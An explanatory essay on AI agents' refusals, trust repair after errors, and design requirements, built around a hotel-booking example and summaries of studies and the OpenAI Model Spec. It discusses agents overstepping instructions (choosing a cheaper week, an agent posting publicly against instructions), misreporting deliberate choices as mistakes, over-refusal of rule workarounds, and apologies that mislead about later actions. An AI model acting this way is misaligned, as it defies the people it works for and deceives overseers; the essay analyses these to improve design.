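An AI agent shouldn't copy this, because users act on what they believe it has done. If it answers the manager's request with friendly remarks about the hotel's booking terms, she may think the rooms are secure and tell her team. It can still do part of a task, such as reserving the refundable rooms, as long as it says it hasn't paid for the others. The five styles didn't include this kind of openly partial help. The closest was the refusal with an offer of related help, which people liked less than the vague reply, so people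 may like an agent less for being honest.

The study also found that how well a reply matched people's expectations explained more of their reactions than anything else the researchers measured, while the motives people were assigned hardly mattered. This suggests that a refusal may annoy the manager less if the agent tells her at the start that finance has to approve non-refundable bookings, though the researchers didn't test such a warning.

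An agent may also have to decline because it doesn't know the answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of them, depending on the group. About half of the answers it gave were false. In some groups it added a short reason for refusing, for example that it couldn't find enough relevant information.

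People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, so they hadn't just mistaken them for true answers. When the AI refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance.

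The refusals didn't significantly affect people's overall ratings of the system, which included how trustworthy and competent it seemed. They also rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that always answered. People who especially dislike uncertainty did rate the refusing systems lower. These people were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they would be the most likely to be misled if a developer made an AI guess more often to please them.

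This implies that an agent probably won't lose the user's trust by occasionally refusing and giving a reason, though Nahar and colleagues didn't study refusals to take an action. If it refuses often, better wording is less likely to help. An agent that has to stop the manager every week because of the same rule would do better to ask finance whether she could have standing approval up to a limit. The rule itself may also be wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research showing that models may refuse to help people get around rules no matter how unjust or absurd the rules are. The agent shouldn't break the company's rule on its own judgement, but it can report the problem to someone who can change the rule.

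### Whether people should get what they rate highly

If people prefer an agreeable AI, it may seem patronising for developers to give them something else. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels and then choose one to go on talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent. These people tended to say that it understood them best, and they were more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so many of them may have known that they were choosing comfort over better advice. People may also avoid using an accurate assistant that they dislike, and so not benefit from its accuracy.

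However, people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, people preferred false answers to refusals, and in the study by Jones and colleagues, students couldn't recognise a bad adviser without seeing the answers. Developers also use such ratings to train models. If raters score a confident guess higher than "I don't know", the model learns to guess, and later users get guesses whether or not they would have chosen them.

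An answer that the user likes can also harm other people. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the friend or relative on the other side of the quarrel became less likely to get an apology but didn't rate the answers. If the agent agrees to pay for rooms that finance hasn't approved, the manager may give the agent five stars while the company loses the money.

A user's rating therefore deserves more weight when she can judge what she is rating and would bear the consequences of a mistake herself. The manager knows better than anyone whether the agent was rude, slow or long-winded, so her ratings are a good guide to its manner. They don't reliably show whether one in five was the right estimate, at least until the agent has a record she can check. She also isn't entitled to waive finance's approval by giving the agent a low score for insisting on it.

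The two aims may conflict less than the ratings suggest. Naveed and Fain found that making the model more agreeable than its baseline greatly reduced its accuracy under pressure without significantly increasing approval. They didn't test a persona as firm as the objective one and as warm as the soft-sycophantic one. Its ratings would show how much of the lost trust came from disagreeing with people and how much from the curt tone.

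## Repairing trust after a misunderstanding or a breach

Suppose the team is free only from the 12th to the 14th of May, and the manager sees from the hotel's confirmation that the agent has paid for rooms from the 19th to the 21st. The rooms cost 4,200 euros and are non-refundable. The company stands to lose the money whatever the cause, but the right repair depends on how the mistake happened.

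The agent may have misunderstood her. If she asked for "the week after the trade fair", it may have looked up a different fair. Or it may have known the right dates and failed to book them, perhaps because the hotel's payment page moved the dates a week later when the agent changed the number of rooms. It may also have had the right dates but departed from her instruction and chosen the following week because the rooms were cheaper.

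People mainly doubt an agent's ability after a misunderstanding or a botched booking, but mainly its integrity when it knowingly departs from their instructions. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found a similar difference with robots. Breaches of integrity did more harm to people's moral trust in the robot, while failures of competence affected their trust in its performance.

The confirmation doesn't show which of these happened, and the agent's own account may be wrong. A record of the messages it received and the pages it saw would be better evidence.

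### Repairing a misunderstanding in conversation

People constantly repair small misunderstandings while they talk. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks (1977) distinguished between starting a repair and completing it. A speaker often does both, as in "Book the 19th, sorry, the 12th". When the listener notices the problem first, they usually just point it out ("The 19th?") and let the speaker correct it. Listeners correct speakers outright much less often.

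By this standard, an agent should try to catch its own mistakes before the manager has to. To correct a misreading, she also has to see it before the agent pays. If the agent had written "I'll look at the week after the book fair", she could have corrected it with four words, "No, the trade fair".

Early chatbot researchers studied which repairs users like. In *Resilient Chatbots* (2019), Zahra Ashktorab and colleagues showed 203 people scenarios in which a chatbot had failed to understand someone, and had them compare eight ways of recovering. People generally preferred the chatbot to offer a choice of likely meanings or explain what had confused it, both of which gave the user something to act on. Chatbots then understood far less than current language models do, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

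A more recent experiment had similar results, though. In Konopka and Wiesche's *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (2025), a conversational agent either misunderstood people or failed to understand them at all. People trusted it more afterwards if it apologised, explained the error or offered alternatives than if it attempted no repair. Asking them questions didn't significantly help. Repairs the agent made by itself also worked better than those that needed the user's help, which fits the preference for self-correction.

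This is consistent with the finding that people like good clarifying questions, because a question after the mistake gives users more work when they are already annoyed.

### Apology, denial, explanation and promise

Most research on trust repair considers four things the offender can say after trust has been damaged. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) explains how each is supposed to work.

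An apology expresses regret and admits at least some guilt. It is meant to encourage forgiveness, which means that the wronged person still believes the offender did wrong but holds it against them less.

A denial rejects the blame and often puts it on something else. The delivery robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) said, "The problem was with the room info given to me." Only false denials work by misinforming people, though Esterwood says this of denials in general. If the hotel changed the dates after the agent entered the right ones, the agent should say so and show the manager the evidence.

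An explanation is meant to repair trust by giving people information. The same robot could say "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery", or explain at more length that its camera had a smudge, which a member of staff had since cleaned. The longer version is more useful because it identifies a cause and a remedy, and someone could check both.

A promise moves attention from the past to the future. Esterwood describes it as working by encouraging people to forget, which is a slightly uncomfortable goal for a designer. "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" gives no information about how the agent will prevent the mistake, and if the agent repeats it next month, it will have let the manager down twice.

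An agent can also say nothing, but silence combines the weaknesses of apology and denial. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argued that silence, like an apology, does nothing to remove the suspicion of guilt and, like a denial, gives no sign that the offender will do better. Two laboratory studies with participants from two countries supported this argument.

### Why people may reward a denial

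*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) is the best-known comparison of apology and denial. In its first study, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed interview with a candidate. The interviewer had heard that the candidate once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

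An apology generally repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, and the reverse was generally true when it was about integrity. This pattern held for how honest the students thought the accused woman was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. It did not hold for their ratings of her competence or for a general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

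Kim and colleagues explain this by how people weigh good and bad evidence. People take one home run as proof that a player can hit them, and a few bad days don't change their minds. They also take one act of embezzlement as proof that someone is dishonest, even if that person behaves honestly afterward. An apology for incompetence therefore admits a failure that people can discount and adds a welcome sign of improvement, while an apology for dishonesty confirms the dishonesty, which matters most to them.

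In the second study, 444 students also learned whether the state accountancy board had found her guilty. They trusted her less if her answer turned out to be false. But a candidate guilty of deliberate misfiling who had first denied it scored almost as well on most measures as one who had admitted it from the start. The researchers call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more.

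Neither response restored trust to its level before the accusation. The students were judging a stranger, so the results may differ for someone with a long track record.

An agent that ignored an instruction should not deny it when accused, because a false denial would be another breach of integrity. It would give the manager more reason to distrust the agent, even if she never found out. Research with robots also gives denial little support. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, after failures of both competence and integrity. Discomfort isn't the same as distrust, so this doesn't refute the result for people.

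The accountant did the same thing in every version of the film, and only the explanation of why she did it changed. The wrong hotel booking could also be explained in more than one way. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared partners who let someone down by mistake with partners who did so by choice, such as by taking a route despite the risk. Explaining an error repaired people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice repaired only their belief in its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a person or a robot.

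An agent that deliberately chose the cheaper week would therefore win back more trust by calling the choice a mistake. Developers who train agents on users' ratings could unintentionally teach them to do this, so it is worth checking an agent's explanations against its records.

### What repair achieved in experiments with robots

A meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, summarised by the University of Michigan School of Information, found that robots' verbal attempts to repair trust were, on average, only slightly better than no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best. Results vary widely between studies. An earlier review, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), found that the effects were inconsistent, according to *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023).

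Trust repairs seem to become less effective after repeated failures. Esterwood built a virtual warehouse in which a person and a robot processed ten boxes together, and three times the robot presented a box with the wrong serial number. None of the four repair strategies (apologies, explanations, promises and denials) fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally well. Kim and colleagues would also have expected denials to do badly, because picking the wrong box is a failure of competence. People rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end, so we can't tell from this study whether the early repairs worked and the later ones didn't.

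Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured trust after every event instead. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. In one task, it fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building. In the other, it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task, the robot first succeeded and looked happy, then failed as the researchers had planned. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table gives average trust out of 100.

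| | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

After the failure and apology in the fetching task, people trusted the robot about as much as they had before the first task, when trust was 65.3. The apology raised ratings of the robot's warmth from the mid-60s back to the high 70s, but raised ratings of its competence only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

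Every participant saw the apology, so there is no comparison group to show how much trust would have returned without it. Some of the recovery may be annoyance wearing off. Naderi and colleagues also looked separately at the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, and found that the apology lowered their trust further in the fetching task. Several of them said that on a building site they would want immediate action instead of an apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their preference is reasonable.

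### When a robot declines and says why

The failures in those experiments were mistakes, but in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the robot chose not to do what the person asked. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot partner that they needed for some of the fires. Halfway through, they called the robot and it didn't come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone leave the building. Half of the players got the message "I'm busy." The others were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The game then continued identically for everyone.

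| Trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust when the robot refused, but it helped later, as the players kept working with the robot. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and weigh the reason afterwards. A designer who measured trust only at the moment of refusal would wrongly conclude that explaining didn't help.

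The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each group had only 19 people, and "I'm busy" is unusually rude for a teammate to say during a fire, so its curtness may explain part of the difference. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell nearly as much with the explanation (5.8 points out of 100) as without it (6.4 points). However, ratings of the robot's integrity rose with the explanation and fell without it.

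That last result seems to conflict with Kox and colleagues, who found that explaining a choice didn't repair integrity, but the reasons differed. Most players would accept rescuing someone as a reason, while a partner who takes a known risk may seem careless even after explaining why. If so, explaining a choice helps when the person would have approved of it, and "the rooms were cheaper" won't satisfy a manager whose team can't travel that week.

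A robot may also need a person to give way, as when a cleaning robot has to get people to move. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, adapted ideas from psychology, including negotiation and cooperation, into fifteen strategies for such conflicts. They grouped the strategies by whether they expected people to feel good, neutral or bad about them. In two online experiments with a public cleaning robot and a home assistant, they measured whether people found each strategy acceptable and whether they complied.

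Measuring both is important because an agent might get the manager to wait for finance by nagging her until she gives up. This would count as a success on a measure of compliance, but the nagging would also create a grievance that the next repair would have to address.

### How much carries over to software agents

An office agent can't make a sad face, and its failures are often harder to see. Someone who gets the wrong brick knows at once, but a wrong hotel date can go unnoticed for weeks. Naderi and colleagues' counting task is a closer comparison because the robot was providing information. Trust recovered slightly less in that task. Naderi and colleagues recommend that robots doing such work rely more on evidence, such as a photo or a time-stamped log, than on expressions of regret.

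Studies with language models have had partly similar results. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people a chatbot that had suggested stereotyped careers to a woman, invented a citation or given the wrong time for a reservation. Participants compared three kinds of apology in pairs: a bare "I'm sorry", one that dwelt on the harm and one that explained the cause. For the reservation, the chatbot explained that it hadn't accounted for the time zone.

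People generally preferred the explanation, but they preferred the empathic apology when the chatbot had given biased advice, where the harm was partly an insult. They had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. The explanation in that case was that the chatbot writes from patterns in its training data without checking, which is true of every answer it gives and implies that the error will happen again.

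In every scenario, the chatbot fixed the problem and the fictional user thanked it. The study shows which apology people prefer when the repair succeeds, but not whether they would rely on the chatbot afterwards. The manager's agent can't be sure it can fix the problem, because the hotel may keep the money.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to study what language models do after apologising. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each model played a copy of itself. The researchers told the copies how the last round had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed them each other's messages and then had them choose again. The table shows what happened after a model defected against a cooperative partner and apologised.

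| Model | Cooperated next time | Its partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that it would cooperate next, though its partner often didn't cooperate in return. Claude's apologies were at least informative, since without one it cooperated only 41 per cent of the time. Mistral's apologies could be misleading. After both players had defected, it cooperated in 49 per cent of cases when it apologised and 94 per cent when it didn't. Even when Mistral said it was apologising after its own defection to repair trust, about half of the games ended with both players defecting.

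No people took part in the game, and it tests only willingness, because any model is able to cooperate, while booking the right week also takes ability. Still, the wording of an apology evidently doesn't show how a model will act, and the connection between wording and action differs from model to model.

### An apology that restores trust but not reliability

The main worry about teaching agents to apologise well is that they might recover people's trust without becoming more reliable. Naderi and colleagues' results give this worry some support. Between the failure and the next rating, the robot only looked sad and spoke, yet people rated it more competent than before.

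The firefighting game is less worrying. There too, the robot's later behaviour was the same with and without the explanation, but the players who got the explanation had learned something true and relevant about how the robot set its priorities, so their extra trust was at least partly deserved.

People also become less forgiving after repeated failures. In the construction experiment, 90 per cent would give the robot another chance after one failure, but only 63 per cent after two. An apology may therefore be more likely to get an unreliable agent one more attempt than lasting trust. That extra attempt is tolerable when a robot is fetching foam bricks, but much less so when it could cost another 4,200 euros.

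The manager should wait for better evidence, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that payment pages sometimes reset the dates, and that the agent misses this one time in five if the fault remains and one time in fifty if somebody has fixed it. She starts by putting the chance of a fix at 50 per cent. If the agent would apologise equally well in either case, the apology is no evidence of a fix, and her estimate should stay the same. One correct booking on a page that resets the dates raises it only to about 55 per cent. Ten in a row raise it to about 88 per cent, because an agent that still had the fault would get all ten right only about 11 per cent of the time.

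An apology can carry more information if the one apologizing gives something up to make it. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite research by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who found that people see such apologies as more sincere. Ufeoshi's team also let their models compensate a partner by taking on some of the partner's penalty. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after defecting, both players went on to cooperate, but compensation from Claude and Mistral didn't have the same result.

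An office agent has no money of its own to give up. But if the business that sells the agent refunded the 4,200 euros, it would have a financial reason to fix the fault, and the manager would have a better reason to believe the business will fix it.

### Repairing the wrong hotel booking

Suppose the agent's record shows that it had the right dates, that finance had approved a non-refundable rate for those dates, and that the payment page changed them to the following week. This would be a failure of ability. The evidence suggests repairing trust in five steps: stop, disclose, undo, correct the cause and show the correction. No experiment described here tested the whole sequence.

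The agent should first stop anything that depends on the booking, such as buying flights for the wrong week. It also shouldn't rush to book replacement rooms, because that would spend another few thousand euros before anyone has decided whether to move the trip, and would use the same faulty procedure.

It should then tell the manager at once, without waiting for good news. It might write, "I booked the wrong week, and I'm sorry. The rooms are for the 19th to the 21st instead of the 12th to the 14th. They cost 4,200 euros and the rate is non-refundable. I've stopped booking flights and I'm asking the hotel whether it will change the dates." The message puts the error and its cost before any explanation, and one apology is enough. Finance needs the same facts, because it approved the payment and the company is bearing the loss.

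Next, the agent should undo whatever it still can. A hotel that won't give a refund may agree to move the booking, since it would still keep the money. The agent can ask about this and check whether the company's insurance covers the loss, but it should get approval before accepting a change fee. It mustn't invent a death in the family to win the hotel's sympathy.

To correct the cause, somebody has to make the agent compare the final payment page with the approved request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check for robots in *WSM-Aware HRI*. Their system lists the assumptions behind an instruction and checks each one against the available evidence before the robot acts. They tested it on only ten everyday cases, but the idea suits hotel bookings well because the agent can check the dates, number of rooms and cancellation terms in seconds. The agent should also check its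 other recent bookings, because the same fault may have affected them.

This check would not have prevented the other two kinds of wrong booking. If the agent had confused two trade fairs, the payment page would have matched its mistaken idea of the request, so it would need to read the dates back to the manager before paying. If it had chosen the cheaper week on purpose, it would already have known the dates were wrong, so whoever runs the agent would have to limit what it can buy without the manager's approval.

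Finally, the agent should show that the correction works. It could take ten trial bookings as far as the payment page, including some on pages that reset the dates, and report the results to the manager. The trials are useful only if they are as difficult as real bookings, so she might also approve the next few payments herself. Each time, the agent can show her the dates she asked for next to the dates on the payment page. She can stop checking once they have matched often enough for the amount of money at stake.

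## Design requirements and how to test them

The payment page can catch a wrong hotel date only if somebody has built a check into it. Asking good questions, settling disagreements and repairing mistakes also depend on what the agent knows about the company, what the manager can see and what the payment system allows. Each of these design choices has drawbacks, so designers need to justify and test it.

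### The basic compact

Researchers who study teamwork between people and machines start from an agreement they call the basic compact. When people do something together, they tacitly agree to coordinate, to put the shared goal ahead of some of their own short-term goals, and to correct misunderstandings as they notice them. They also agree to warn each other before they stop cooperating. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital might switch on her hazard lights to warn others that she might break traffic rules.

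The compact works only if each party can predict roughly what the others will do and redirect them when circumstances change. The manager can plan her week more easily if she knows the agent always shows her the dates before it pays. She also needs a way to stop it if the company cancels the trip, and she has to be able to negotiate its goals. If she can't see that the agent is looking for the lowest total price, she won't know there is anything to negotiate.

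For this to be useful, an agent's designers have to make it behave as the compact would lead people to expect, but the agent doesn't have to feel bound by a promise. This requirement can conflict with making the agent adaptable, because an agent that keeps adjusting to the manager's habits may become harder for her to predict.

### Who decides, and whom the agent represents

An agent with several principals needs an order of priority for their instructions. OpenAI (2025) sets one out in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The table gives the order from the October 2025 edition, with examples from the offsite where they fit.

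| Level | Source of the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec that nobody can override | Never help to build biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary these rules by product or user | Special rules for younger users |
| Developer | The business that builds the agent on OpenAI's model | Get finance's approval for non-refundable bookings |
| User | The person making the request | Book the team offsite in Lisbon |
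| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own messages | A hotel page that reads "Book now, no approval needed" |

In OpenAI's chain of command, a higher level overrides a lower one, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. OpenAI wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result, partly because it values human autonomy.

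This order doesn't resolve every conflict in the offsite example, because it ranks messages by where they come from, not by what each person is entitled to decide. If the manager and someone in finance both write to the agent as users, their messages have equal authority and the later one prevails. The manager could then undo finance's refusal by replying to it. If the agent finds the travel policy on the company's intranet, the policy is a tool result and has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some.

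The developer's instructions therefore need to state that the policy is binding, that finance decides on non-refundable bookings, and how the agent can verify that a message comes from finance. Somebody has to write these rules and keep them up to date. A strict rule can also make the agent wait a week for approval of a three-euro museum ticket, which is absurd, so the company might set a minimum amount for requiring approval.

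The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally gives most weight to Anthropic, then to businesses that deploy the model, then to users, but this isn't a strict ranking. For instance, a business can restrict what the model does for users but can't make it work against them.

OpenAI has also revised its rules. Under the 2025 edition of the Spec, models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's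 announcements, adds that the revision includes new guidance on memory and oversight.

Published rules describe what a developer intends, but models may not follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Spec.

The office manager may not know whom the agent answers to, even if the agent does. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer. It gives developers broad latitude because it expects businesses with overly restrictive rules to be less competitive. Competition might restrain an online shop, but the office manager has to use whichever agent her company has bought.

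The agent should therefore disclose whose interests it represents whenever they affect the result. Suppose the company has a deal with a hotel chain and the agent lists that chain's hotels first. It could write, "These are listed first because the company has an agreement with the chain." The manager then knows that the order may not reflect what suits her team. Disclosure may expose terms the company would rather keep private, though the agent needn't reveal the size of any discount. A general notice on every message would probably be worse, because she would soon stop reading it.

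### A record that survives and stays current

Even a clear instruction can get lost in a long task. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the product shortens it, prioritising the newest and most relevant information. OpenAI notes that users may not realise this has happened or know what information the model still has. Suppose the manager mentions on Monday that a colleague uses a wheelchair, and the agent chooses the hotel on Thursday after reading 200 web pages. If Monday's message has been cut, the agent may pick a hotel without a lift.

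The agent therefore needs a record of instructions and agreements that doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. But a record can become outdated when decisions change. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied this problem in a scientific team, a machine-learning team and their own workplace at Microsoft Research. The researchers' own agents consulted written goals first, but those goals often stayed the same when the team's thinking changed. Much of the newer reasoning was somewhere in 186 meeting transcripts.

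The scientific team had an agent ask its members structured questions one at a time. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question, which exposed a disagreement they hadn't noticed. The team talked through such differences and agreed on answers, but much of the discussion never reached the agent's files. When someone else took over the work, they could often see what the team had done but not why.

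Lindley and colleagues recommend that systems help people judge whether a goal or plan is still current, whether something has replaced it and who accepts it. Their evidence comes from small qualitative studies, and nobody has yet tested the framework they built from it. But the idea is easy to apply to the offsite, where the record might contain these entries.

| Entry | Decided by | Status | Reason |
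|---|---|---|---|
| 12th to 14th of May | Manager | In force | The team is free only then |
| Step-free access | Manager | In force | A colleague uses a wheelchair |
| Riverside hotel | Manager | Replaced by the cheaper hotel with a minibus | The riverside hotel exceeded the room-rate cap |
| No non-refundable booking without approval | Finance | In force | Company policy |

The reasons are useful when something changes. If the riverside hotel lowers its price, the agent can see that the objection to it no longer applies and ask the manager whether she wants to reconsider.

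Keeping such a record takes work, and a longer one isn't always better. Lindley and colleagues cite research in which files of background information made agents more expensive to run but didn't generally improve their success. They suggest keeping the reasoning people would later need to assess a decision, rather than every exchange. Privacy is another reason to keep less, since the manager's colleague may not want a permanent entry about the wheelchair. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT's list of remembered facts, which users can see and delete, as a good step.

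### Showing assumptions and pausing before irreversible steps

A plan can be wrong as a whole even if every part of it looks reasonable. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday. It books scenic flights with several stops and a luxury resort far from the meeting. The user might catch the mistake at once if the itinerary began with "I have assumed that this is a holiday". Without that sentence, she would have to read the bookings closely to infer it.

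Bansal and colleagues also warn that too much detail can overwhelm people. The agent should therefore leave out assumptions that wouldn't change the plan and list the rest from highest to lowest expected loss, which is the chance that an assumption is wrong multiplied by the cost if it is. For example, a 30 per cent chance that the team doesn't want breakfast, which would waste 100 euros, is an expected loss of 30 euros. A 3 per cent chance that the agent has looked up the wrong trade fair, which would waste the 4,200 euros for the rooms, is an expected loss of 126 euros. The trade fair should come first, even though the agent is much surer about it.

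Showing an assumption is of little use if the agent acts before anyone can read it. Lindley and colleagues suggest pausing at what they call consequential moments, when an action depends on information that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. Paying for the rooms and emailing the dates to the whole team are both such moments.

Publishing something is also an irreversible step, because other people can read and copy a post before anyone deletes it. In 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had posted publicly against its instructions. The case bears most directly on the requirement to pause before irreversible steps. It is also a reason not to rely on instructions alone, because an agent that disregards one instruction may also disregard an instruction to pause. A company could also set its payment system to refuse every non-refundable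 charge that lacks a code from finance, whatever the agent does.

Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. A request for approval should therefore show the manager the dates she asked for next to the dates on the payment page, along with the price and cancellation terms. Mirsky and colleagues also suggest letting users limit an agent's resources, tools and scope in advance. For example, the manager could let the agent make refundable bookings of up to 300 euros without her approval.

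The agent also needs a rule for when nobody replies. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction if two of the Spec's root-level principles conflict. Inaction is usually safer with a non-refundable room too, but it can also have irreversible results, such as losing the last hotel within the budget. The agent should tell the manager when the offer expires and that it won't book the room if she doesn't reply, so that she can decide whether to leave her meeting.

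### Challenging the agent and reaching a person

Suppose the room-rate cap is 150 euros and the agent rejects a hotel that costs 155. The manager knows that the price includes 8 euros of tourist tax, which the policy excludes from the cap. To challenge the decision, she needs to see which rule and figures the agent used, correct the price and have the agent apply the rule again.

If they still disagree, she needs to reach a person with the authority to overrule the agent. That person also needs the rule, the figures and her argument, or she will have to start again. Lindley and colleagues observed the same problem when one member of a team took over another's work.

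Appeals take staff time, and finance would have little reason to install the agent if its staff still had to review every refusal. The agent can reduce the number of appeals by correcting obvious mistakes itself. But sending appeals to someone who can only repeat the agent's answer would be a poor way to save staff time, because the manager would wait longer and still have no remedy.

### Limits on persuasion

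An agent can mislead people without saying anything false. If the company prefers the cheaper hotel, its agent could mention the good reviews and free breakfast and leave out the hour on the bus. Mirsky and colleagues point out that such selective disclosure can change someone's decision, and that emotional displays can influence people in negotiations.

Every summary leaves something out, but designers can require that the choice of facts not depend on which option the company prefers. They can also rule out invented deadlines and expressions of disappointment meant to change the manager's mind. If she has the authority to decide, the agent should make its case once and then accept her decision, unless it learns something new.

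The drawback is that the agent will sometimes be right and fail to convince her. It might mention only once that there is a one-in-five risk of missing the connection, and the team might then spend the night in Madrid. That is acceptable for an ordinary inconvenience that she has the right to risk. If somebody could get hurt, the agent should be allowed to repeat the warning or involve another person.

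### Creating situations that test the requirements

Developers can check whether an agent meets these requirements by deliberately creating situations in which it could fail.

| Requirement | Situation | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | Finance refuses a booking, then the manager tells the agent to go ahead | The agent doesn't pay and tells her that finance has to decide |
| Disclosure | The company's instructions favour one hotel chain | Users can say afterwards whose interests affected the list |
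| Record | The manager states a need early, changes another term halfway and gives the agent hours of other work | The plan meets the early need and uses the new term |
| Assumptions | The request leaves out one detail that affects the plan and several that don't | The agent clearly shows what it assumed about the important detail |
| Pause | The payment page changes the dates, and nobody answers the request for approval | The agent doesn't pay |
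| Challenge | The agent wrongly refuses some requests and rightly refuses others | Users get the wrong refusals reversed, and the right ones stand |
| Limits on persuasion | The company prefers one hotel in half of the runs and another in the rest | The agent reports the same important facts about both hotels every time |

An agent that never booked anything would pass several of these tests, so each test needs a counterpart in which the agent should go ahead, such as a non-refundable booking that finance has approved.

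Developers also have to repeat the tests, because an agent can act differently when it gets the same request again, as Bansal and colleagues note. An agent that ignores finance once in 50 attempts has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 runs without a mistake. Developers would need about 150 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Even then, the tests only show how the agent behaves, not whether people trust it when they should.

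### Measuring good and faulty results separately

A questionnaire can measure how people feel about an agent, but a higher score is good only if the agent deserves it. Mirsky and colleagues recommend judging success by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, rather than by their approval alone. To do this, testers have to know which results are good and which are faulty, and record how often people accept each kind.

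Suppose a company is testing two ways for its agent to present a finished plan. At first, people accept 60 per cent of good results and 40 per cent of faulty ones. Process A raises these figures to 75 and 55 per cent. Process B also raises the acceptance of good results to 75 per cent, but cuts the acceptance of faulty ones to 25 per cent. In the table, a right decision means accepting a good result or rejecting a faulty one.

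| | Before | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results accepted | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Faulty results accepted | 40% | 55% | 25% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right decisions if half of the results are faulty | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Right decisions if a fifth are faulty | 60% | 69% | 75% |

Only process B improves discrimination, people's ability to tell good results from faulty ones. Process A makes them more willing to accept any result, much as the assistant's questions did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Someone who measured only how often people accept good results would think the two processes were equally successful.

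The last row shows that the total number of right decisions can also mislead. When most results are good, accepting more of everything raises the total even if people have become no better at spotting faults. Process A may still be worthwhile where mistakes do little harm, because if a fifth of the results are faulty, people accept four extra good results for each extra faulty one.

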